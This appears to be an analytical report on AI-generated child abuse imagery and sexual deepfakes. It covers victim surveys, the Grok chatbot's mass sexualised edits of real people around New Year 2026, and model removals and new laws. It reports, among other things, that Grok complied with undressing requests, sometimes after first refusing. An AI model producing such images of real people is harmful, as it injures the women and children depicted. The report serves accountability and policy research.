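A survey can find victims whom no hotline or police force knows about. The foundation cites a study by UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL, which found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25.

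The researchers must have reached the figure of 1.2 million victims by multiplying the share of surveyed children who answered yes by the number of children in each country, so its precision depends on the samples. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 children in one country, a rate of one in 25 would mean that 40 answered yes. Sampling error alone would then give a range of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%, and even the low end would represent a large number of children.

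The answers can be wrong in both directions. Many children will never learn that a fake of them exists, or will not tell an interviewer. A child who does find a sexual picture of herself cannot tell whether it was made with a generative model, an older face-swapping program or a photo editor. The survey is therefore good evidence that this form of abuse is common, but poor evidence about which technology is responsible. It also has no round from before 2022, so it cannot show how much of the abuse is new.

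Reports from children in the UK suggest that faked sexual images of them are becoming more common. Report Remove, a service run by the foundation and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves so that platforms can block them. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. The children themselves judged the images to be fake, and the total includes ordinary photo editing. Some of the increase could also be because more children have heard of the service. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* adds that by the end of June, analysts had acted on 268 reports involving suspected fakes as confirmed CSAM.

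Other surveys measure fear. A 2024 survey by Girlguiding, a British youth organisation, found that 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to make fake images of them or to impersonate them. In 2026 the UK Safer Internet Centre found that 60% of young people worried about inappropriate AI images of themselves, and found similar levels of concern among children as young as eight. News coverage can raise these numbers even if the number of victims stays the same. The fear is still a harm in itself, and it affects far more people than the fakes do.

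### Offenders who are children themselves

In several of the best-documented cases, the victims' classmates made or spread the images. In Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in 2023 as victims of undressing apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In Romania, a school student did the same to 11 classmates. In 2024, thousands of fakes circulated through South Korean networks on the messaging app Telegram, affecting more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. The foundation reports that more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

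Because it counts arrests, that figure will overstate teenagers' share of the people who make such images. A boy who sends a fake to a class chat leaves witnesses who know his name, while an adult who keeps his files on an offline computer may never come to anyone's attention. Even so, NCMEC, which has identified more than 275 children depicted in AI CSAM, also reports that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child.

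When teenagers use ready-made apps, as in the Spanish case, their offences are evidence more about undressing services than about the safeguards in a model's weights.

### Evidence of harm to victims

Most of the direct evidence about how AI imagery affects its victims is testimony. One survivor, whom *The Guardian* called Megan, had been free of her abuser for more than a decade when she learned that people could alter the old images. She said she feared that new versions might make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse, which copies of the originals could not do.

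Another case shows how difficult it is to separate AI-generated abuse imagery from earlier fabricated images. The foundation describes the former child actor Mara Wilson as a victim of AI-generated CSAM. But her own article from January 2026 has a headline about AI "putting others through my nightmare", which suggests that someone abused her picture by older means. If so, her experience is evidence of how harmful fabricated images can be, and that they existed before the open models did.

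The largest numbers come from a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said they already had been. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of their trauma. All the respondents had suffered abuse that was photographed, and the survey predates image generators by five years. The fear of recognition plausibly carries over to a realistic fake, because a stranger who sees one cannot tell that it is fake. The survey cannot show how severe the effects are for a child whom nobody has physically abused.

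In a 2022 study, 10% of 1,546 respondents said they sought contact with children online at least weekly after viewing abuse imagery or other illegal violent content. The study is by the same organisation as the 2021 survey of people who view CSAM and has the same weaknesses.

Generative AI most clearly changes what an offender needs in cases of extortion. Usually the offender persuades a child to send a nude picture and then threatens to publish it. NCMEC has seen cases in which the child refused and the offender made an explicit image of the child and used that as the threat, so refusing did not protect the child as it once would have. Photo editing could already produce a crude substitute, but AI images are more realistic and easier to make, and both matter when the threat depends on other people believing the picture.

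### Why the model is usually missing, and what follows for premise 3

None of these sources is designed to identify the software that made an image. Hotline analysts need to decide whether an image is criminal and get it taken down, and the model that produced it does not affect that decision. The CyberTipline's form has a single box for AI involvement. Police publish arrests and charges. Children who answer surveys have seen at most the finished image.

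Premise 3 depends on how much harm open releases added. To estimate that from a count of images, one would have to know what share came from open-weight models and how many of those images offenders would have made anyway with older software or closed services. The hotline, police and survey data provide neither figure. Hypothetical percentages applied to the foundation's 8,029 items for 2025 show how much this matters. If 90% came from open models and a fifth of those would have existed without them, the releases account for about 5,800 items. If half came from open models and offenders would have made 60% of those by other means, the releases account for about 1,600. The data don't rule out either result. A count also ignores that some images do more harm than others.

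The sharp rise in video is the best available clue to whether open models added to the harm. Synthetic abuse videos went from 13 to 3,443 in the year that several open video models appeared, and the foundation's analysts say offenders adopted the models at once. A detector also attributed most of the abusive videos in Cui and colleagues' sample, from another forum, to open models. Closed video services were improving over the same period, so timing alone can't show that open models caused the rise, and the foundation says only that the open models "may" have contributed. If they did, they added a harm that older tools produced on a far smaller scale. Before 2025, analysts mostly saw faces swapped onto existing footage.

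The foundation notes that metadata in a generated image sometimes identifies the model, software and adapters used to make it. Publishing a count of the images whose metadata identifies a model would be a modest change in record-keeping, and it would give researchers a minimum figure for each model that they could compare from year to year as new ones appear. The count would miss offenders who remove the metadata, and they may well be the more careful ones who work offline.

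## A closed service with weak safeguards: Grok in 2025 and 2026

Hotlines and police can rarely say which model made an abusive picture. With Grok the source was clear, because the chatbot's own account posted the pictures on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk's AI company, xAI, built Grok into X and also offers it through a separate app and website. xAI runs the image tool, Grok Imagine, on its own servers, so it could have refused any request, but for about two weeks around New Year 2026 it did not refuse enough of them. During that time, users turned photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, into sexualised images that anyone on X could see.

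### Two weeks around New Year

xAI had had warnings. In May 2025 an investigative report found Grok undressing women in photographs and posting the results, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes a letter that campaign groups sent that August, which warned that xAI was one small step away from a flood of non-consensual fakes.

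X added a button for editing images on 29 December, according to The Independent, and the German broadcaster DW reported that many complaints followed. A musician in Rio de Janeiro posted a picture of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve, and versions showing her nearly naked were soon circulating. When she objected on X, other users asked for more explicit ones.

On 2 January, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok and counted 102 that asked it to edit a photograph so that the person in it appeared to wear a bikini. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, together 27% of the requests. A filter may have blocked some of the others, but most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so the reporters could not always see the result.

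xAI was slow to respond, and reporters who wrote to it received an automatic reply dismissing the press. *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces an apology that the Grok account posted for a sexualised picture of two young girls. A user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology, so it was not a statement by the company.

X limited image editing to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and Business Standard's *Mother of one of Elon Musk's children sues xAI over explicit images* (2026) notes that this applied to paying users too. The same day, Musk wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok" (Delouya, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, 2026).

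By then several governments had acted. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, India's IT ministry wrote to the company, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

### How many images

Bloomberg, in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), published a count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes. She analysed everything the Grok account posted on X during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 pictures an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. (Indicator gave this as the total for the whole day, which understates it 24-fold.)

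The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made. The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The newspaper ran 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to pick out images of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, found 12,995 sexualised pictures in a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, which scales up to about 3 million.

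The table converts the estimates to hourly rates. It includes an early one by Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, which called its own figure conservative.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | About 60 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Bikini requests that Grok met fully or partly | About 170 |
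| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 11,400 |

The lowest figures come from the first days of the craze and from methods that would miss a lot. Reuters, for example, followed one kind of request by hand. The three highest figures are within a factor of two of each other, which is decent agreement given that they cover different days and define "sexualised" differently.

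None of the three measures how many people were harmed. A sexualised picture may show someone who does not exist, or a user who wanted a bikini picture of herself, and one victim may appear in hundreds of pictures. TechSpot reports that Oh compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such pictures, which together averaged 79 an hour. Grok's rate appears 85 times as high, but undressing services deliver most of their pictures privately to customers, so researchers cannot count them.

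CCDH estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of apparent children, scaling up from only 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a generated picture adds more uncertainty. Musk's denial does not contradict the estimate, because he was talking about nudity and a picture can sexualise a clothed child.

### The lawsuits

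SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, so the later lawsuits name SpaceX. By late November, SpaceX faced more than a dozen suits from individuals, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

The first prominent lawsuit came in mid-January from Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children. She alleges that Grok kept making degrading images of her after she objected, and that it altered a photograph of her at 14. Her lawyers argue that Grok is a defective product. xAI sued her in Texas in return, arguing that its terms of service require users to bring disputes there, as The Hans India's *Elon Musk-linked AI Grok faces lawsuit over alleged explicit deepfakes* reported.

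A South Carolina woman filed a class action on 23 January. According to her complaint, as summarised in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026), X refused to take down an altered picture of her, which stayed up for three days. She also alleges that xAI's published instructions to the chatbot set no limits on adult sexual content.

In the most serious claim, made in August, a survivor of childhood abuse alleges that pictures of that abuse were used to train Grok and that Grok has produced new ones of her. Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, quotes her lawyers as saying that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified such images. Jankowicz, a campaigner who has herself been a target of sexual deepfakes, treats the claim as fact, though it has not yet been established. If the claim is true, a closed service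 has produced new abuse images of a known victim, which the Internet Watch Foundation had already documented with adapters for open models. Stanford's researchers could search Stable Diffusion's training data because LAION had published the list of images. Nobody outside the company can do that for Grok, so the training claim will probably depend on what a court makes the company disclose.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue. They allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safety and left out protections that other developers treat as standard, including adequate testing before release. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) lists further allegations that Musk pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine, that its safety team had two or three people, and that the January paywall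 raised X's mobile in-app revenue by 18% in a day.

The company blames its users for the explicit images. In a statement printed in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it said that people who generated them broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It also said that it tightened the safeguards promptly and that software now checks every request and every finished picture. The claim that users worked hard to get around the safeguards is difficult to reconcile with the requests Reuters tallied, which users made openly and in plain words. But most of the Reuters cases were bikini pictures of adults, not explicit images, so the company and Reuters may partly be describing different things. In the UK, where the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of herself, the company argues that obviously fictitious content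 cannot breach anyone's privacy.

### What control of the servers made possible

Keeping Grok's weights private protected nobody until xAI used the control this gave it. On 14 January, the company made one change that applied to every user of X. Stability AI could not have made such a change for every user of Stable Diffusion 1, because it had released the weights.

After the change, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in early February and found that its public account no longer produced the flood of images. But the separate chatbot still complied, even when reporters warned it that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Ofcom (2026) records that in January the company also blocked users of the standalone service from generating images of real people in revealing clothing. Both accounts could be right if the block was unreliable or depended on location, and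 the company said in January that it would restrict such images "where it's illegal". Virginia alleges that its investigators could still get sexualised pictures of real people shortly before it sued in November, ten months after the announcement, and that Grok sometimes complied after refusing.

Nobody appears to have repeated the CCDH sample for pictures made after 14 January, so we don't know how far the volume fell. A repeat would be inexpensive and would measure the drop for the public account, but not for the chatbot, whose pictures only the user sees.

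Changing the model also did not remove pictures already posted. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29% of the sampled sexualised images of children were still on X on 15 January. One owner controlled both the model and the site, so it was unusually well placed to find such images.

Governments can sue, question or block the owner of a closed service, but progress has been slow. In October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken its duties, and it said gaps in the law kept it from investigating images made inside the standalone service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the European case was also open in early December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread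 of CSAM as a low risk. Regulators did get some results without a ruling. Ofcom credits its discussions with the company for the restrictions on the standalone service. Regulators have no equivalent company to contact about an adapter that strangers share among themselves.

The third advantage of a closed service is that the company keeps records. When xAI sued a user in July 2026, it drew on what his account had uploaded and requested between December and February (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Nobody has such records for a person who runs Stable Diffusion at home.

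Records help only if the company passes them on in a usable form. According to Virginia's complaint, xAI sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation between September and December 2025. If NCMEC classed them all as AI-related, they would make up about a third of the 400,000 such reports it received that year from companies other than Amazon. The state alleges that more than 90% of xAI's reports were at first unusable to police because xAI had left out basic details about the user.

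Oregon cites a further rise in reports by xAI and X, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, as evidence of weak safeguards. The rise may be evidence of that, but the total includes X's ordinary reports, and a company that starts looking harder will also report more.

### Casual users and committed offenders

People on X asked for these pictures under their own account names. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, told Hendrix she was surprised that anyone would make such a request on the record.

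The Internet Watch Foundation has seen the opposite attitude on the dark web, where offenders have advised each other against using online services, including Grok Imagine, to make AI CSAM. Some forums ban members who try. Offenders fear that a company will keep records that identify them. This caution puts them at a disadvantage, since open models trail commercial services by several months, according to an estimate the foundation cites.

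Safeguards affect casual users and committed offenders differently. Casual users take the easiest tool available. Undressing services usually took some effort or payment, and X removed both for anyone who already had an account. A firm refusal will stop many of these people, at least until they find something equally easy. Committed offenders want privacy and will learn to run a downloadable model at home to get it. The records a closed service keeps deter them even when its filters are poor.

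This division is only approximate. The company has said in lawsuits against users that some of them used Grok to make sexual images of children, so a sexual interest in children does not by itself make someone careful. There is also no survey of the people who used Grok in January, so it is a reasonable guess from their behaviour that most of them would never have installed a model.

If every closed service refused to make abuse imagery, committed offenders would hardly be affected, but casual users would have to look for an undressing service, and most of those probably run on open weights.

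### Four releases compared

Model weights can be open or closed and safeguards strong or weak, which gives four combinations. Comparisons usually cover only two of them, a closed service with strong safeguards and an open release with weak ones. Grok adds a third, a closed service with weak safeguards.

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed service** | DALL-E 2: no known abuse at scale | Grok, around New Year 2026: about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days |
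| **Open weights** | Stable Diffusion 2.0: few sexual variants, but few variants of any kind | Stable Diffusion 1.x: more than 37,000 sexual variants on one site |

The Grok entry has the strongest support because the pictures were public, three separate counts put them in the thousands per hour, and the company changed the service in response. The parties dispute who is to blame. The Stable Diffusion 1.x entry is nearly as well supported. Several kinds of evidence show people using the model to make sexual images of real people and children, although many of the variants counted in the table have innocent uses.

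DALL-E 2 is placed where it is because Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of large-scale abuse. That is weaker than evidence that there was none, and only OpenAI has the logs. DALL-E 2 was also an earlier, less capable model with a much smaller reach than Grok. Oregon's complaint cites company filings that put the combined audience of X and Grok at about 550 million people a month, so part of Grok's total reflects the size of that audience as well as its weak filter.

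Stable Diffusion 2.0 has the least support. Calling its safeguards strong probably overstates them, since brief retraining undid a similar filter in the laboratory. Users also had little reason to attack version 2 while they could download version 1 for free.

That last problem affects the whole table, because people can move from one cell to another. Casual users go to the easiest tool, which in January 2026 was a closed service. A strong safeguard on one release, open or closed, reduces total abuse only to the extent that users don't have a comparable tool that is just as easy to use.

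## What happened when sites, developers and governments intervened

Since 2024, sharing sites have banned variants, a developer has withdrawn a model, and governments have passed new laws. They all acted when the first open image models were already on people's computers. According to premise 4, nobody can undo a release. Each intervention is a chance to test this premise by comparing how easily people could get the models, and how much they used them, before and after.

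The evidence on whether files stayed available is better than the evidence on how people used them. Journalists and researchers have traced where files went after a site removed them, but nobody appears to have counted the abusive images people made in the months before and after a removal.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor and told users that it would stop taking card payments on 23 May, so they could no longer buy the credits they spent on generating images, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The same month, it announced a ban on models that depict real people, blaming pressure from payment firms and new rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would seriously hamper the making of non-consensual pornography,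 "at least temporarily".

Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period. Volunteers had started organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai first hinted at policy changes, and sped up once it announced the ban. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

404 Media reported that Civitai had hosted more than 50,000 models of real people, so about one in ten reappeared on Hugging Face through this effort. The share would be about one in seven if measured against the Oxford researchers' count of 34,439 at the end of 2024.

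Some of the rest survived on the archive site that Cui and colleagues examined. The original site had deleted 63% of the sexual variants they found there. That figure doesn't show what share of deleted variants survived, because the researchers collected only links that still worked and so missed any variant that had disappeared completely.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ban may have pushed the sharing of adapters, models and similar resources onto an anonymous forum. The study analysed 282,154 posts from a long-running discussion there between June and November 2025, and found that mentions of these resources rose briefly in July and August. It can't confirm that the ban caused the rise, because its data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier level to compare with. Alibaba also released a new version of its Wan video model in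 July, which could have caused a similar rise.

There are also signs that the ban made celebrity adapters harder to get. Medeiros and colleagues report a July 2025 discussion in which a user said that people now had to make new ones privately and that adapters for some women could not be found. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if the ban made finished files scarcer without taking away anyone's ability to train new ones.

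Downloads would be the most direct measure. Based on the Oxford audit's total, people downloaded likeness variants from Civitai about 570,000 times a month on average up to the end of 2024. A matching count for the copies on Hugging Face and the archive site would show how much of that downloading continued, but none appears to exist.

Payment firms also pressed a second site, Tensor.Art, which said in July 2025 that it was "temporarily" restricting sexual content and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. This kind of pressure works on businesses that need customers' card payments, but not on volunteers who share files for free.

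### Slow removals at Hugging Face

Kamachee and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The site therefore needed no new policy to remove the reposted models, but it had difficulty enforcing the rules.

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer also found a model designed to make sexual images of an actress as a teenager, which had been available for almost five months. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some of the tools but still hosted many others. Most of the users Transformer had identified a year earlier still had accounts, although Hugging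 Face had deleted some or all of their uploads.

In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven made fake nudes without the testers having to get around any safeguard, according to *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Nine tools are too few to estimate how common this is across the site. But the test points to a weakness in bans like Civitai's. A site could remove every likeness adapter and still host tools that make fake nudes, because a tool that edits any photograph doesn't need an adapter for the person in it.

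After Civitai's ban, the files moved to another host, so the ban's effect depended on how strict that host was. The ban might have achieved much more if Hugging Face had blocked the uploads in the same week.

### Withdrawing a model and cleaning a dataset

In August 2024 Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original page on Hugging Face, 22 months after Runway had published it there. Other users had already made copies, and some were soon available on the same site. The licence was irrevocable and allowed people to share these copies. Many variants were also complete models with their own altered copy of the weights, so they kept working without the original page.

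Cui and colleagues' forum data from early 2026, about a year and a half later, give a rough idea of how much people still used the older models. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, which includes SDXL, a later model that nobody had withdrawn. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images and 18.2% of the others, or roughly 27% overall. The rest of the family accounted for about 16%, or some 2,100 images in six weeks. Few people used version 2 for sexual images, so most of these probably came from version 1.

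No comparable figure exists from before August 2024, so the withdrawal may have reduced use of the model somewhat, though newer models would have done so anyway. Even so, this is the clearest support for premise 4, because people on one forum were apparently still using the model's family to make thousands of abusive images after the publisher took the model down.

LAION also reissued its list of training pictures that month. It had taken the original offline in December 2023, after the Stanford researchers found child abuse imagery in it, and the new version left out links to known abuse material. Developers who use the cleaned list avoid training new models on those pictures, but existing models retain whatever they learned. Kamachee and colleagues stress that developers had already used the original list widely, including for Stable Diffusion models still in common use. Nobody seems to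 have counted how many developers have since switched to the new list.

### Whether mitigation is pointless once one unsafe model is out

Some people argue that once one capable model without safeguards is public, careful developers and sites achieve nothing, because abusers will use that model instead. Kamachee and colleagues reject this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They argue that making a tool harder to find or use reduces harm even if determined people can still get it.

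Their main evidence comes from online piracy. They cite the finding that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, and a study in which people shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. Pirated films remained available throughout, so a measure can be worth taking even when patient users can get around it.

The comparison with pirate sites works best for undressing services, because people have to find both before they can use them. About a quarter of visits to the ten largest undressing services came from search engines, so removing the services from search results could plausibly turn some of those visitors away. It would have less effect on the half of visitors who went there directly and presumably knew the address.

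Making files harder to find works less well for downloadable image models than for pirated films. A person who pirates films has to search for each new one and meets the obstacle each time. Someone who has downloaded an image model can use it on any number of victims without searching again. New base models give sites another chance, because people who want better pictures have to find the new model and variants made for it. But within months, uploaders had made variants of Flux that depict real people.

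Another difference is that the study counted purchases. A frustrated pirate can buy the film, but someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no legal version to buy and must either give up or look elsewhere. The 11 to 14% is therefore not an estimate of how much abuse a similar measure would prevent, or even of how much piracy fell, since some people who stopped pirating presumably bought nothing.

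Search engines are also an unusually good place to intervene because most people use one of a few. No single model-sharing site is in that position, as the reposting of models from Civitai to Hugging Face showed.

The forum data are in some ways better evidence for friction than the piracy studies. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for someone to make an image, and only 62 received a reply that supplied something. If people who can't make images themselves rarely get them from strangers, then keeping the tools difficult to use prevents abuse. Medeiros and colleagues used software that reads the text of posts, so they probably missed some replies. Makers on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied did answer requests, so the rate varies between forums. People whose requests went unanswered may have gone to an undressing service instead.

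Medeiros and colleagues followed the small minority of users who posted under a name and found 71 who had previously only talked or made requests but began sharing their own images during the study. Of those, 40 had earlier been in contact with members who taught others, so the researchers recommend targeting the teachers. The recommendation is sensible, but the paper does not compare these 71 with people who had the same contact and never made an image. The contact may only show that active members talk to more people, including teachers. A better reason to target instruction is that guides often disappear. Many of those the researchers examined had gone offline by the time they submitted the paper.

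Withdrawing financial rewards can also change behaviour quickly. Medeiros and colleagues tracked mentions of undressing services in six Reddit communities, where two-thirds of the users who mentioned a service also posted a referral link that could earn them credits. In October 2025 one service changed its terms so that it could cancel those credits, and mentions of it fell sharply, though some users moved to a competitor. Mentions measure advertising, not the number of images made, but the episode suggests that cutting off rewards may do more than deleting individual posts.

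Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available model shapes what people build and expect afterwards. The history of Stable Diffusion 1 supports this. Their argument is a reason to act before the first release, but it weakens the case for acting later, when users already have their tools and habits. It gives developers of a new kind of model, such as video generators in 2025, more reason for care than it gives developers of another image model.

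Action taken after a release therefore still matters, as the friction argument holds, because casual users depend on sites, services and instructions that somebody can remove. The evidence is too thin to say how much abuse removing them prevents, and it gives little reason to expect much effect on people who already have the files.

### Whom the laws reach

A law can apply to the developer who publishes a general-purpose model, the person who modifies it, the site that hosts the result, or the person who makes or keeps the images. Most of the new laws apply to people who make or keep the images. The table leaves out older offences, such as possessing CSAM.

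| Law | Developer of a general open model | Modifier | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating sexual images of adults without consent | No | No | No | Yes |
| UK offence on models made or adapted for CSAM | No | Yes | Yes, if it knowingly supplies one | Yes, for possessing such a model |
| EU prohibition on AI systems that produce CSAM | Possibly | Probably | Unclear | Yes, for intentional use |
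| US Take It Down Act | No | No | For images, not models | Only for sharing images |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Yes, if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Possibly | Possibly | No |

#### The United Kingdom

UK law has long treated realistic synthetic images of child abuse like photographs. Until recently, it punished people for sharing fake sexual images of adults, or threatening to, but not for making them. Creating such an image intentionally and without consent has been an offence since February 2026, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. The offence carries an unlimited fine and covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

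Medeiros and colleagues describe a forum discussion from August 2025 in which a user pointed out that UK law still allowed people to make sexual images of celebrities. The new offence closes that gap, but it applies only to the person who makes the image, and police can enforce it only if they know the image exists.

The UK's Crime and Policing legislation, which the government introduced in 2025, creates an offence of possessing, making, adapting or supplying an image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This covers an adapter trained on photographs of an abused child. Police would no longer need to find a finished image, because the file itself would be illegal. The law can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but anyone who kept one would risk prosecution.

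The words "made or adapted" exclude developers of general-purpose models, who built them for other purposes, and may also exclude some of the files offenders use. Because models can combine concepts, an offender might need only a general model and an adapter for adult pornography, neither built for CSAM. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the older offences and find an image.

The same legislation allows the government to authorise organisations, such as AI developers and child-protection bodies, to test whether models can produce CSAM. Without that permission, the testers could be committing a crime. Testing is most useful before a developer publishes the weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. But the power does not require developers to test, so one that doesn't want to know the result can decline.

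#### The European Union

New prohibitions under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, explains that they cover AI systems specifically intended to produce CSAM, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and from which CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification". The rules also prohibit intentionally using any AI system to make such material, and allow a limited defence for legitimate work such as authorised testing.

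The part about foreseeable outcomes could cover the developer of a general open model, whom few other laws cover. Much will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Leaving out a detachable filter hardly seems significant, so the developer of a model that depends on one could be breaking the law. Further training is harder to classify. Creţu and colleagues undid a data filter with 16 minutes of training on one graphics card, which is easy for an expert but hard for most people. But using an adapter that someone else has made takes almost no effort.

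If regulators treat retraining that takes little compute as a significant change to the model, the developer will only have to ensure that the model behaves well as released. If they don't, the developer will have to show that its safeguards withstand such retraining, and no published defence for image models has been shown to withstand a determined attempt to defeat it. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, since people misuse open models mostly through modified versions, but it would come close to prohibiting capable open image models, which INHOPE says the rules are not meant to do.

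A developer who publishes only weights may also be able to argue that the AI Act's prohibitions do not apply to it. The prohibitions cover AI systems, which the Act defines separately from models. A system is a model with further components, such as an interface. The Act's exemption for open-source releases will not help the developer, because it does not extend to prohibited practices. The provisions are too new for any regulator or court to have settled whether they cover weights alone.

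EU lawmakers also reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 to update the criminal law on child sexual abuse. According to INHOPE, the agreement covers AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM, much like the UK offence. The European Parliament and the member states must still formally adopt it, and each country must then write it into national law.

#### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images online, including synthetic ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to take such images down when a victim asks. Medeiros and colleagues mapped everyone who contributes to this abuse and found that the Act holds only two groups responsible: those who post the images and the platforms that host them. The Act does not cover people who train adapters,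 write guides or run undressing services unless they also publish images.

A victim can't use the Act to make a sharing site delete an adapter made to depict her, because a model file is not an image. She could presumably demand the removal of sexual preview pictures on the adapter's page. The Act also appears to have pushed some activity into private encrypted groups. Long-standing members of the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied directed others to such groups, and some said they did so because they believed the law did not cover sharing there. That belief may be wrong, but researchers and police will find it harder to see what happens in those groups.

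State law can go further. Arkansas Act 827, enacted in April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfake material, if it had no "reasonable safeguards". Kamachee and colleagues cite it as a law aimed at models rather than content. A developer could argue that its filter was reasonable when it released the model, even if users could run the model without it. A court would have to decide whether such a filter is enough when the weights are open.

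#### The Seventh Circuit on private possession

In August 2026 the federal Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-made abuse images at home if they do not depict a real person. The case concerns a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing AI-made sexual images of minors, and with sending some to a minor. According to Jankowicz, he had used Stable Diffusion.

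The judges relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on computer-generated images of children who do not exist, partly because making them created no victims. The appeals judges wrote that they had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but could not redraw them.

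Jankowicz argues that the 2002 reasoning no longer applies, because Stable Diffusion's training data included pictures of abuse and so real children did suffer for these images. Her argument is stronger against the people who assembled the data and trained the model than against someone who later used it, because only the former could have kept those pictures out. Her argument also depends on how much the abuse pictures contributed to a particular output, which nobody has measured.

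The ruling is narrow. It removed only the possession charge and left in place the charges for production, distribution and sending images to a minor. It does not protect images of identifiable children. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court could still take up the question.

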